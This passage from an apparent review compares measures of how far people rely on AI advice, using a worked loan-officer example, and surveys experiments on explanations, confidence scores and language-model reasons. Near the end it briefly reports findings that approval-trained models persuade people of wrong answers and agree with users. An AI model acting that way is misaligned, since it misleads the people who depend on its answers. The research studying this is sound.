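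The choice of view also changes the measured rate of overreliance. Without an explanation, the officer accepts 27 of the AI's 35 wrong forecasts, so the traditional overreliance rate is 77 percent. If we count only the 20 wrong forecasts where her own first answer was correct, she accepts 12, or 60 percent. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review has a third formula, which divides those 12 by all 50 disagreements and gives 24 percent. Anyone comparing overreliance rates from different papers therefore has to check the denominator of each.

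### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues measure behaviour in disagreements with two ratios:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person held firm ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

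Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. For the 100 loans, they come out as follows:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 21 / 30 = 0.70 | 27 / 30 = 0.90 |
| Relative self-reliance | 8 / 20 = 0.40 | 4 / 20 = 0.20 |
| Correct decisions | 35 + 21 + 8 = 64 | 35 + 27 + 4 = 66 |

The explanation halves the officer's resistance to bad advice but still raises accuracy by two points, because the AI is right in 30 of the disagreements and the officer in 20. Raising relative AI reliance by 0.20 gains 0.20 × 30 = 6 correct decisions, and lowering relative self-reliance by 0.20 loses 0.20 × 20 = 4. If the officer had been right in 30 of the disagreements and the AI in 20, the same changes in behaviour would have led to two fewer correct decisions.

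Schemmer and colleagues call the pair of ratios the appropriateness of reliance. They reserve "appropriate reliance" for complementary performance, where a person does better with the AI than either does alone. Without an explanation, the officer makes 64 correct decisions, one fewer than the AI alone, so her reliance is not appropriate. With the explanation she makes 66, which beats both the AI's 65 and her own 55, so her reliance counts as appropriate even though she now gives up 16 of her 20 correct answers. This is a good reason to report the two ratios separately. Schemmer and colleagues accept that other levels may suit other goals, such as meeting legal or ethical requirements.

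A perfect score on both ratios would give 85 correct decisions, since neither the officer nor the AI gets the remaining 15 right. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach it in practice, because some AI errors are random and have no pattern for a person to notice.

Cabitza and colleagues use the same cells in a different measure, one of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output uncritically. As given by Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, it divides the odds that a case ends with the person giving up a right answer by the odds that it ends with the person keeping one against wrong advice. A value above 1 indicates a harmful influence. For the loans, it is (12/88) ÷ (8/92) = 1.6 without an explanation and (16/84) ÷ (4/96) = 4.6 with one. Because these odds are calculated over all 100 cases,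 the result also depends slightly on how often the officer and the AI agree, which makes it harder to compare across studies than relative self-reliance.

### Separating discrimination from acceptance

The two ratios can change because the officer has become better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones (discrimination) or more willing to accept forecasts of any kind (acceptance tendency). Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, can separate these causes.

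*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) treats correct advice as the signal and wrong advice as the noise. The hit rate H is the share of correct advice that a person follows, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong advice they follow. When we count only disagreements, H is the relative AI reliance and F is 1 minus the relative self-reliance.

The theory assumes that each forecast strikes the officer as more or less believable. Correct forecasts seem more believable on average, but the impressions vary along two bell curves of equal width that overlap. She accepts a forecast if it seems believable enough to pass her threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves is her discrimination, d′, and the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between them is c:

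d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means she can't tell right advice from wrong. A negative c means she accepts advice readily, and a positive c means she tends to reject it.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| F | 0.60 | 0.80 |
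| d′ | 0.52 − 0.25 = 0.27 | 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44 |
| c | −½ × (0.52 + 0.25) = −0.39 | −½ × (1.28 + 0.84) = −1.06 |

The large change is in c, which shows that the explanation made the officer much readier to accept whatever the AI forecast. The gap between H and F is ten percentage points in both columns, but d′ rose slightly because the formula gives more weight to a gap near 100 percent than to the same gap near 50 percent. The rise of 0.17 is no evidence of better discrimination, because with only 50 disagreements in each condition, the standard error of the difference in d′ is about 0.6.

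We can also measure how many correct decisions she gained by telling good advice from bad. Without the explanation, she followed the AI in 33 disagreements and got 64 decisions right. If she had picked those 33 at random, she would have got 61.6 right on average, so she gained 2.4. With the explanation, she followed the AI in 43 disagreements and got 66 right. Picking those at random would have given 63.6 on average, so she again gained 2.4. The whole improvement of two decisions therefore came from accepting more advice.

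Schemmer and colleagues argue that people in their experiment were not simply accepting more advice, because that would have lowered relative self-reliance significantly. It fell only from 72 to 69 percent when people saw the highlights, which was not statistically significant. But a study can miss a moderate fall. When the formulas are applied to their group averages, d′ rises from 0.04 to 0.23 and c falls from 0.56 to 0.40. These figures suggest that people became somewhat readier to accept advice and slightly better at discriminating, although a d′ of 0.23 is still close to no discrimination.

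*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more direct test. Explanations in ordinary language raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But the researchers found no evidence that explanations affected people's acceptance of correct advice differently from their acceptance of incorrect advice. People overrode incorrect advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A single score for appropriate reliance would have made the explanations look more helpful than these separate results do.

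Real people are often more stubborn than the officer in the example. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. When people were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer only 34 percent of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 80 percent of the time. These averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. Because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases, people would often have done better by accepting more advice, even without better discrimination. Across 16 conditions in which the AI explained its advice, Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern of better discrimination or greater acceptance.

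d′ and c can be impossible to calculate from small samples. An officer who accepts every wrong forecast has an F of 1, for which z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of chances. An officer who accepted two wrong forecasts out of two then has an F of 2.5 / 3 = 0.83 instead of 1.

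That is a crude estimate of one person's behaviour, so it is usually better to analyse many people together. Restricting the analysis to disagreements also shrinks the sample. If 125 officers each see four wrong forecasts, the study has 500 trials with a wrong forecast. If officers first answer 20 out of every 35 of these correctly, as in the example, only about 286 count towards relative self-reliance.

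Researchers who doubt the assumption of two equal bell curves can use other measures of discrimination and bias. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses A′, a measure of discrimination that runs from 0.5 for none to 1 for perfect. In the loan example, A′ rises from 0.60 to 0.65, and d′ also rises.

### Comparing the officer with a rational decision-maker

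Neither d′ nor the two ratios show how well the officer could have done with the information she had. The usual error counts can also conflict. Without an explanation, she gets 64 decisions right and the AI gets 65, which suggests she should rely on it more. But 12 of her errors come from accepting wrong advice and only 9 from rejecting correct advice, which suggests she should rely on it less.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that such contradictions arise because the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes two problems. People may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, and they may follow it in the wrong cases. To separate these problems, Guo and colleagues compare people with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the file, the person's first answer and the AI's forecast. This decision-maker knows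 how often the person and the AI are each right for files of that kind, and chooses the answer with the better expected result.

Suppose that 20 of the 50 disagreements concern seasonal workers, about whom the officer is right 15 times and the AI 5 times. In the other 30, the AI is right 25 times and the officer 5 times. Guo and colleagues' framework then uses four quantities:

- The rational baseline, R₀, is the best result from always following the same source. Here it is the AI's 65.
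- The rational benchmark, R, is the best result from choosing case by case. The rational decision-maker follows the officer on seasonal workers and the AI on everyone else, and gets 35 + 15 + 25 = 75 right.
- The mis-reliant benchmark, Rᵐ, is the best result for someone who must follow the AI exactly as often as the officer does, but can choose the cases.
- B is the officer's actual result.

The officer's losses are shares of the improvement that was possible over the baseline, R − R₀, which is 10 decisions here:

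reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

Without an explanation, the officer follows the AI in 33 disagreements. A rational decision-maker who also had to follow it 33 times would do so in the 30 cases without seasonal workers and in 3 of the others, and would get 73.5 cases right on average. With the explanation, the officer follows the AI in 43 disagreements, so the rational decision-maker must follow it in 13 cases with seasonal workers.

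| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of disagreements in which she follows the AI (60% is best) | 66% | 86% |
| Rᵐ | 73.5 | 68.5 |
| B | 64 | 66 |
| Reliance loss | 15% | 65% |
| Discrimination loss | 95% | 25% |

Without the explanation, nearly all of the loss comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues reinterpret one earlier experiment on explanations in the same way. Telling the officer to trust the AI a little less would barely help her, but pointing out that it is weak on seasonal workers could help a lot. With the explanation, most of the loss comes from following the AI too often.

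The discrimination loss could have fallen without her learning to tell the cases apart. Someone who always followed the AI would have a discrimination loss of zero, because there would be no choice left to get wrong, but a reliance loss of 100 percent. A low discrimination loss is therefore a good sign only if the reliance loss is also low.

An advantage of this framework is that it measures a wrong level of reliance by how much worse it makes decisions. If the officer and the AI were equally good at every kind of case, her reliance loss would be zero however often she followed the AI. The framework also doesn't penalise her for following a forecast that was likely to be right but turned out wrong. Guo and colleagues credit *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) with distinguishing such "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on how well the person and the AI could have been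 expected to do, from the usual "outcome-graded" kind.

The benchmark is hard to estimate because real loan files are nearly all unique, so researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right for each one. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate two bounds. For the upper bound, they treat the results in the data as if the rational decision-maker could have known them, which would give 85 for the 100 loans. For the lower bound, they group similar files and find the best choice for each group, as we did with seasonal workers. If the bounds are far apart, the study can't show how much room for improvement there was.

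The benchmark also assumes that an explanation adds nothing for a rational decision-maker, because the explanation is calculated from the file and the AI's forecast. That decision-maker would already know how the AI errs on Mondays or with seasonal workers. A real officer might learn this only from the explanation, so the benchmark shows how well she could do in principle but gives little indication of how easily she could reach that level.

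### Which measure to use

If a study records first answers and both kinds of mistake are about equally serious, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are the simplest measures. They show which kind of behaviour changed, and anyone can check them from the counts. d′ and c are useful for testing whether an explanation helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice or just made them accept more of it. Guo and colleagues' framework needs more data, but it shows whether the bank should try to change how often officers follow the AI or help them recognise its mistakes.

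An explanation can raise accuracy and still lose the bank money if some errors cost more than others. Suppose that in all 50 disagreements, the AI forecasts repayment and the officer forecasts default. Refusing an applicant who would have repaid costs the bank 1 unit, and approving a loan that defaults costs 3. Without an explanation, the officer refuses 9 good applicants and approves 12 bad loans, which costs 9 + 36 = 45. With one, she refuses 3 good applicants and approves 16 bad loans, so she makes 19 errors instead of 21, but they cost 3 + 48 = 51. Ignoring the AI every time would have been cheapest, at 30, while always following it would have cost 60.

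Guo and colleagues' framework can handle this directly, because it calculates every benchmark in payoffs. The baseline would now be the officer alone instead of the AI. Signal detection theory can also take costs into account. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses it to find the threshold that maximises the expected payoff. For the disagreements in the example, the standard formula is:

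best threshold = (wrong advice / correct advice) × (cost of accepting wrong advice / cost of rejecting correct advice)

With the costs above, the threshold is (20/30) × (3/1) = 2. The officer should accept a forecast only if her impression of it is at least twice as likely when the advice is correct as when it is wrong. With equal costs, the threshold would be 0.67, so she could accept forecasts on much weaker evidence. Therefore, no single value of c is right for every task.

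The ratios are harder to calculate when people see the advice immediately, without giving a first answer. The bank's main comparison is likely to work this way, since asking for a first answer can make officers more careful than they would be at work. Results from a randomly assigned group without AI can then replace the missing answers. In the example, this group would be right on 20 of the 35 loans that the AI gets wrong (57 percent). Officers with the AI but no explanation are right on 8 of them (23 percent), so they keep about 23 / 57 = 0.40 of the correct answers. On the 65 loans that the AI gets right, accuracy rises from 54 to 86 percent, which is 32 of the 46 percentage points available, or 0.70.

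These estimates match the ratios calculated from first answers, but only because nobody in the example abandons an answer that the AI confirms. They also describe the group as a whole, so they can't show which officers changed their minds.

Another option that does not require first answers is to apply signal detection theory to the task itself. A hit is a default that the officer forecasts, and a false alarm is a good loan that she labels "default". Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used this method with 290 people who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no AI, while others received recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but people with recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Their c was lower by 0.19 with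 recommendations alone and by 0.34 when the AI also gave explanations and signs of its uncertainty.

Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias. However, the starting value of c in their statistical model was 1.16, so people without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. The recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Whether that was harmful depends on how serious each kind of error is. This version of c also measures people's readiness to report a theme, not their readiness to accept the AI's advice.

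All of these methods need modification when the answer is a number. If the officer first puts the chance of default at 40 percent, sees the AI's estimate of 64 percent and moves to 52, she has moved half of the way to the AI's estimate. Researchers call this fraction the weight of advice (here, 12 / 24 = 0.5). Like the switch rate, it measures only influence, so researchers also need to check whether her new estimate is closer to the truth.

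### Automation bias in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware that they may rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override an output. The article doesn't mention the opposite tendency, to reject correct outputs.

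Like Article 13, it will not apply to credit assessment until December 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the amendments that postponed it did not change the Act's core obligations.

Article 14 requires awareness of automation bias but sets no limit on it and does not specify how to measure it. Of the measures above, relative self-reliance measures this bias best.

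## Highlighted features, examples and confidence scores as aids to reliance

To avoid following wrong forecasts, the loan officer needs some way to recognise them. A confidence score is the most direct. If the AI predicts a default with 95 percent confidence, she has more reason to accept the forecast than if the confidence is 64 percent. A feature attribution might show that the AI relied on something irrelevant, such as the day of the week, or that no factor stood out. Similar past cases let her compare the applicant with people whose outcomes the bank already knows. If some of them defaulted and others repaid, the forecast is probably unreliable.

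In interviews for *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), users of a bird identification system liked seeing the AI's confidence. They also tended to prefer explanations that compared parts of the bird in their photograph with typical examples of the species. But the best-known experiments on whether such information improves decisions, dating from 2020 to 2024, had mostly disappointing results.

### Confidence scores

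A confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that forecasts with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. Even then, the officer needs a more accurate way to decide when the score is low. Suppose a calibrated AI makes 60 forecasts with 90 percent confidence and 40 with 55 percent. It gets 54 + 22 = 76 right. The officer accepts the first 60 and decides the other 40 herself. The total falls to 54 + 20 = 74 if she is right on half of those, and rises to 54 + 28 = 82 if she is right on 70 percent.

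Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found something close to the first situation. They had 72 crowd workers predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more, first alone and then with the AI's help. The researchers picked equal numbers of cases from five levels of AI confidence between 50 and 100 percent. Half the participants learned how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

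Participants who could see the AI's confidence score switched to its answer more often when the score was above 80 percent. Without the score, they switched about equally often at every confidence level. Seeing it made their trust better calibrated but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Participants alone were right 65 percent of the time and the AI 75 percent. The AI did better at every confidence level, so keeping their own answers when it was unsure did not help. They seldom disagreed with it when it was confident, so they had few chances to gain by switching.

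Some participants also knew each person's marital status, which their version of the AI did not use. This extra information made no significant difference either, perhaps because the AI was almost as accurate without it (83 percent, compared with 84 percent with it).

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence score with a bar chart of feature attributions. People who saw the chart did not rely on the AI more when it was confident. They had to add up eight bars to find out which answer the AI favoured and how strongly. Only nine people saw the charts, so this is weak evidence that attributions have no effect.

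### Highlighted features

Larger experiments on highlights soon followed. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that explanations had helped in earlier studies only where the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. In such a study, anything that makes people agree with the AI raises their score. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

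The researchers recruited 1,626 crowd workers and ended up with about 100 in each condition of each task. Some participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews was positive or negative, others did the same for 50 book reviews, and the rest answered 20 logic questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the LSAT questions.

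| Condition | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Alone | Only the task |
| Confidence | The AI's answer and its confidence |
| One answer explained | The same, with an explanation of the AI's answer |
| Two answers explained | The same, with an explanation of its second choice as well |
| Adaptive | An explanation of one answer when the AI was confident and of two when it was not |

For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words, and another group saw adaptive highlights that a researcher had picked by hand. For the LSAT questions, a researcher wrote short arguments as explanations, because no automated method at the time could produce reasonable ones. Participants in the review task earned 5 cents per correct answer and a bonus if their accuracy was above 90 percent, a level they could not reach by copying the AI.

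People who were shown the AI's answer and its confidence score did better than either people or the AI alone in all three tasks. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82 percent, the AI alone 84 percent and the two together 89 percent. When participants also saw an explanation, they scored 88 percent. No form of explanation significantly improved on showing just the answer and confidence score in any task, and hand-picked highlights did no better than automatic ones.

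These averages combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so people were accepting more of both its correct and incorrect advice. Highlights can have this effect by drawing attention to a review's enthusiastic opening sentence, so that the reader stops before the negative ending. Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. Of 409 people whose comments the researchers analysed, 17 mentioned doing so, and 29 mentioned using an explanation to skim the text.

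On the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of its mistakes on these reviews were easy to spot, so participants learned to rely on it less. They could learn this quickly because they found out after every review whether they had been right, whereas a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults.

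The adaptive explanations made people agree less often with the AI when it was unsure, but accuracy did not improve significantly. Once people became suspicious, they still had to find the right answer themselves, and nothing warned them about errors the AI made with high confidence.

Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the LSAT results with their framework, which distinguishes following the AI too often from following it in the wrong cases. Participants in every condition followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss.

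Guo and colleagues' main calculation uses the upper bound for the rational decision-maker, which exaggerates how much people could have gained, but the lower bound supports the same conclusion. They suggest that explanations should describe when the AI tends to be right as well as how it decides.

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) also found that participants could tell to some extent when the AI was right, but that explanations made no significant difference to this ability.

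### Similar cases

Examples seemed more promising than feature-based explanations in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), which compared the two on two prediction tasks while participants thought aloud. The feature-based explanations did not improve decisions and increased overreliance. People made better decisions with examples, and together with the AI they did better than either people or the AI alone. The study attributes the difference to how explanations interact with people's intuitions about the right answer, the features that matter and the AI's limitations.

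A year later, Casolin and colleagues reached a less favourable result with 274 people. Participants identified the birds in 12 photographs, first alone and then with an AI that was right about seven. The highlights marked the parts of the photograph that influenced the AI, and the examples were two similar photographs from its training data. A fourth group saw highlighted examples. The values of d′ (discrimination) and c (acceptance tendency, where lower means readier to accept) are rough because they are calculated here from the group averages.

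| Explanation | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | d′ | c | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 66.9% |
| Highlights | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 65.5% |
| Examples | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 65.4% |
| Highlighted examples | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 63.4% |

People who saw examples adopted correct advice significantly more often than people who saw highlights, but they also abandoned their own correct answers significantly more often than people who saw no explanation. No group did better than the one that saw no explanation. The examples appear to have made people more willing to accept advice without making them better at judging it.

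The examples did help people understand the AI in one sense. In a second task, participants guessed the AI's answer from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong and both examples showed the species it had named, people guessed its answer 34 percentage points more often than they did with comparable highlights. As in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments, being able to predict the AI did not help people reject its mistakes.

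Two differences in design may explain why examples did better in the 2023 study. Its participants thought aloud, which can make people engage with explanations they would otherwise skip. It also showed the examples' labels, which Casolin and colleagues left out. A loan officer learns much more from a similar borrower's case if she can see that the AI predicted repayment but the borrower defaulted.

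### The combined evidence

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed these effects.

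Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment with three tasks, an AI was right 73 percent of the time both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People scored 55 percent on the reviews alone and 69 percent with the AI. On birds, they scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

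They suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations. The result supports scepticism about explanations in general but does not show that every explanation is useless. Experiments with and without explanations differed in tasks, participants and AI systems, and there were too few experiments to test whether explanations work only with some kinds of AI. The average effect on accuracy can also be close to zero because explanations help when the AI's advice is right and hurt when it is wrong, as in Bansal and colleagues' study.

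The latest evidence is similar overall. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI. As of October 2026, the analysis covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI do better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 results that allow a comparison with either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better, the combination does worse (g = −0.35).

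In the new analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). The analysis excludes simple classifiers, so this result does not reverse the earlier findings on highlights and confidence scores. The result is also exploratory, and the gains could come from people accepting more advice, whether right or wrong.

### Explanations that let the user check the answer

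Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* argues that the poor results arise because an explanation leads to complementary performance only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. Most explanations instead describe how the AI arrived at it.

Suppose an AI's answer is that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, the user must solve the maze herself or take the answer on trust. If the AI draws the route, she can trace it, and if it crosses no walls, the answer is right. How the AI found the route doesn't matter, so the explanation need not be faithful. Fok and Weld compare this to problems in computer science that take very long to solve but whose solutions are quick to check.

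Even an AI that is usually wrong is useful if people can check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 80 percent of the time and an AI that is right 10 percent of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they accept those answers and work out the rest themselves, which gives an expected accuracy of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82 percent.

This advantage disappears if the maze has three exits and the task is to find the nearest one, because a route to the recommended exit does not show that the other two are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that showing only this route would not produce complementary performance, but that showing the shortest routes to all three exits would.

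An explanation's form matters less than what it lets the reader check. For example, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can confirm where Albert Einstein was born, but a few highlighted phrases of praise can't show whether a film review is positive overall, because the review may criticize the film elsewhere.

A loan forecast is at the other extreme. The officer can confirm that the applicant missed two payments, but nothing in the file can prove that he will default. Two applicants may have identical files and the same forecast, yet only one may repay. Fok and Weld's theory implies that explanations will rarely help much with such forecasts.

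Their review of 29 tasks from earlier experiments matches this. All five tasks whose explanations allowed verification showed complementary performance, meaning that people and the AI together did better than either alone. Another 21, including tasks on lending, income and rearrest, had explanations that did not allow verification, and they did not show complementary performance. The remaining three showed it without verification, but they also showed it without explanations.

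This near-perfect pattern is less convincing than it looks because Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, without using independent raters. One of their five successes is a trivia experiment that Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had earlier listed among the studies without complementary performance. They had also noted that it did not report the AI's exact accuracy on the questions used. The successful examples in the 2023 think-aloud study are also difficult to classify, since a similar example is evidence for an answer but doesn't prove it. Fok and Weld can reply that verification is a matter of degree, and that an explanation only has to make checking easier. This view is more realistic, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless researchers rate how checkable an explanation is before they see the results.

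The officer can still check whether the AI had good grounds for a forecast. If the missed payments were a clerical error, or the attribution includes 20 points for Mondays, she has a reason to disregard the forecast. Fok and Weld accept that explanations sometimes expose serious flaws like these, but think this is rare. More often, the AI is wrong for a reason that sounds credible. The AI can also give a wrong explanation for a correct forecast, which may lead the officer to reject it.

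### Wrong explanations of right answers

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when an AI's answer and its explanation do not match. A short test divided the 136 participants into 83 bird experts and 53 non-experts. Each participant identified the birds in 12 photographs, first alone and then with the AI's answer and an explanation. Some participants received a written description of the bird as the explanation, and others received three similar photographs.

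Each participant saw three cases of each combination of a right or wrong answer with a correct or incorrect explanation. Morrison and colleagues called an explanation correct if it fitted the species the AI had named. One incorrect description gave a cerulean warbler a grey head. A set of photographs counted as incorrect if at least two showed a different species from the one named.

| Result | Correct explanation | Incorrect explanation |
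|---|---|---|
| Non-experts' final accuracy with descriptions | 49% | 43% |
| Non-experts' final accuracy with photographs | 49% | 37% |
| Experts' relative self-reliance with photographs | 0.29 | 0.57 |

When the AI was right, incorrect photographs made people less willing to adopt its answer. Relative AI reliance fell by 0.26 among non-experts and by 0.16 among experts, though the fall among experts could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Incorrect descriptions had no clear effect on non-experts' reliance, perhaps because they could not tell that a description was wrong. Using words like "definitely" rather than "might be" in the explanation also made no significant difference.

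When the AI was wrong, the photographs had the opposite effect on experts, who kept their own right answers about twice as often if the photographs were incorrect. In one case, the AI called a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler, but all three photographs showed Tennessee warblers. This explanation was incorrect by Morrison and colleagues' definition, yet it showed the right answer. The photographs were also the closest matches by the model's own internal features, so the mismatch may have been a faithful sign that something had gone wrong.

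Photographs that all agreed with the AI's answer made that answer more persuasive, whether or not it was right. This may be why examples lowered relative self-reliance in Casolin and colleagues' study, where nearly all the examples matched the AI's answer. If the bank hid examples that contradict the forecast, its system would look more coherent, but its officers would lose one of the few warnings they get.

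*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reports that people's cognitive style, such as whether they handle words or pictures better, affects how they make decisions with each form of explanation. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that unfaithful or overly complex explanations can lead people to distrust good outputs.

Incorrect written explanations can also do harm. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people classified architectural styles with an AI's help. Incorrect text explanations lowered their accuracy both with the AI and when they later did the task alone. A loan officer who reads incorrect explanations of correct forecasts may thus decide well on the current applications but learn mistaken ideas that they apply to later ones.

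## Reasons written by language models, reasoning traces and two-sided arguments

A language model can write a fluent paragraph in support of any forecast within seconds. If the bank uses one to explain forecasts for the $20,000 application, it can justify "default" by citing the missed payments and the new job, or "repayment" by citing the savings and the salary of $48,000. A colleague who had to defend the wrong forecast might hesitate or leave gaps, but the model's two paragraphs may read equally well. The officer therefore learns little from the fact that a forecast comes with good reasons.

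A model's written reasons and reasoning trace may not reflect how it reached its forecast. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite studies that found only a loose relation between the correctness of a trace and the correctness of its answer. They also note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the trace, not the trace itself. An officer who reads such a summary has even less direct evidence of how the model reached its forecast, because the summary may misrepresent the trace.

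### Explanations, sources and length

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied the supporting details that language models add to their answers by default. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. The participants used these explanations, looked for sources and became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself.

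The researchers then tested all three features with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with the help of an invented language model called "Theta". Participants saw both right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation, and with and without links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Despite this difference, explanations and links both made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

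Links may work less well outside the laboratory. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, point out that Kim and colleagues had vetted the linked pages, and that participants opened them only 22 to 28 percent of the time. The minority who read a good page linked under a wrong answer can discover the error, but an irrelevant or invented page would not reveal it and could still make the answer look well supported.

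People also relied less on wrong answers with a self-contradictory explanation than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and these contradictions had arisen naturally, so something else about those questions may have made people suspicious. But the result fits what the people who thought aloud had said.

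In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read a question and a language model's explanation of its answer, then estimate the chance that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, which users normally don't see.

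People overestimated how often the answers were right when they saw the models' default explanations. The choice of questions may account for part of this. The researchers picked questions across the whole range of internal confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55 percent of its set and PaLM 2 on 50 percent. Someone who expected the models to do as well as usual would have guessed too high. But the choice of questions cannot explain why longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate.

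The same experiments suggest a remedy. Some explanations opened with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to the truth and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The wording serves as a confidence score, so it works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

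Training can make explanations more persuasive. Developers often adjust language models using people's ratings of their responses, and Kim and colleagues note that people prefer longer and more detailed explanations. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human approval made its answers convince people more often without making them correct more often, and people with limited time approved more of its mistakes. Palod and colleagues cite later findings that training models to please users can make them less accurate and more inclined to agree with the user. They suspect that this is why one-sided justifications are so persuasive, although they did not compare models with and without such training.

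### Traces, summaries and two-sided reasons

Palod and colleagues compared the main kinds of explanation that language models offer. They recruited high school graduates and gave each one eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The graduates knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. The AI had answered half of the problems incorrectly, and participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether its answer was right.

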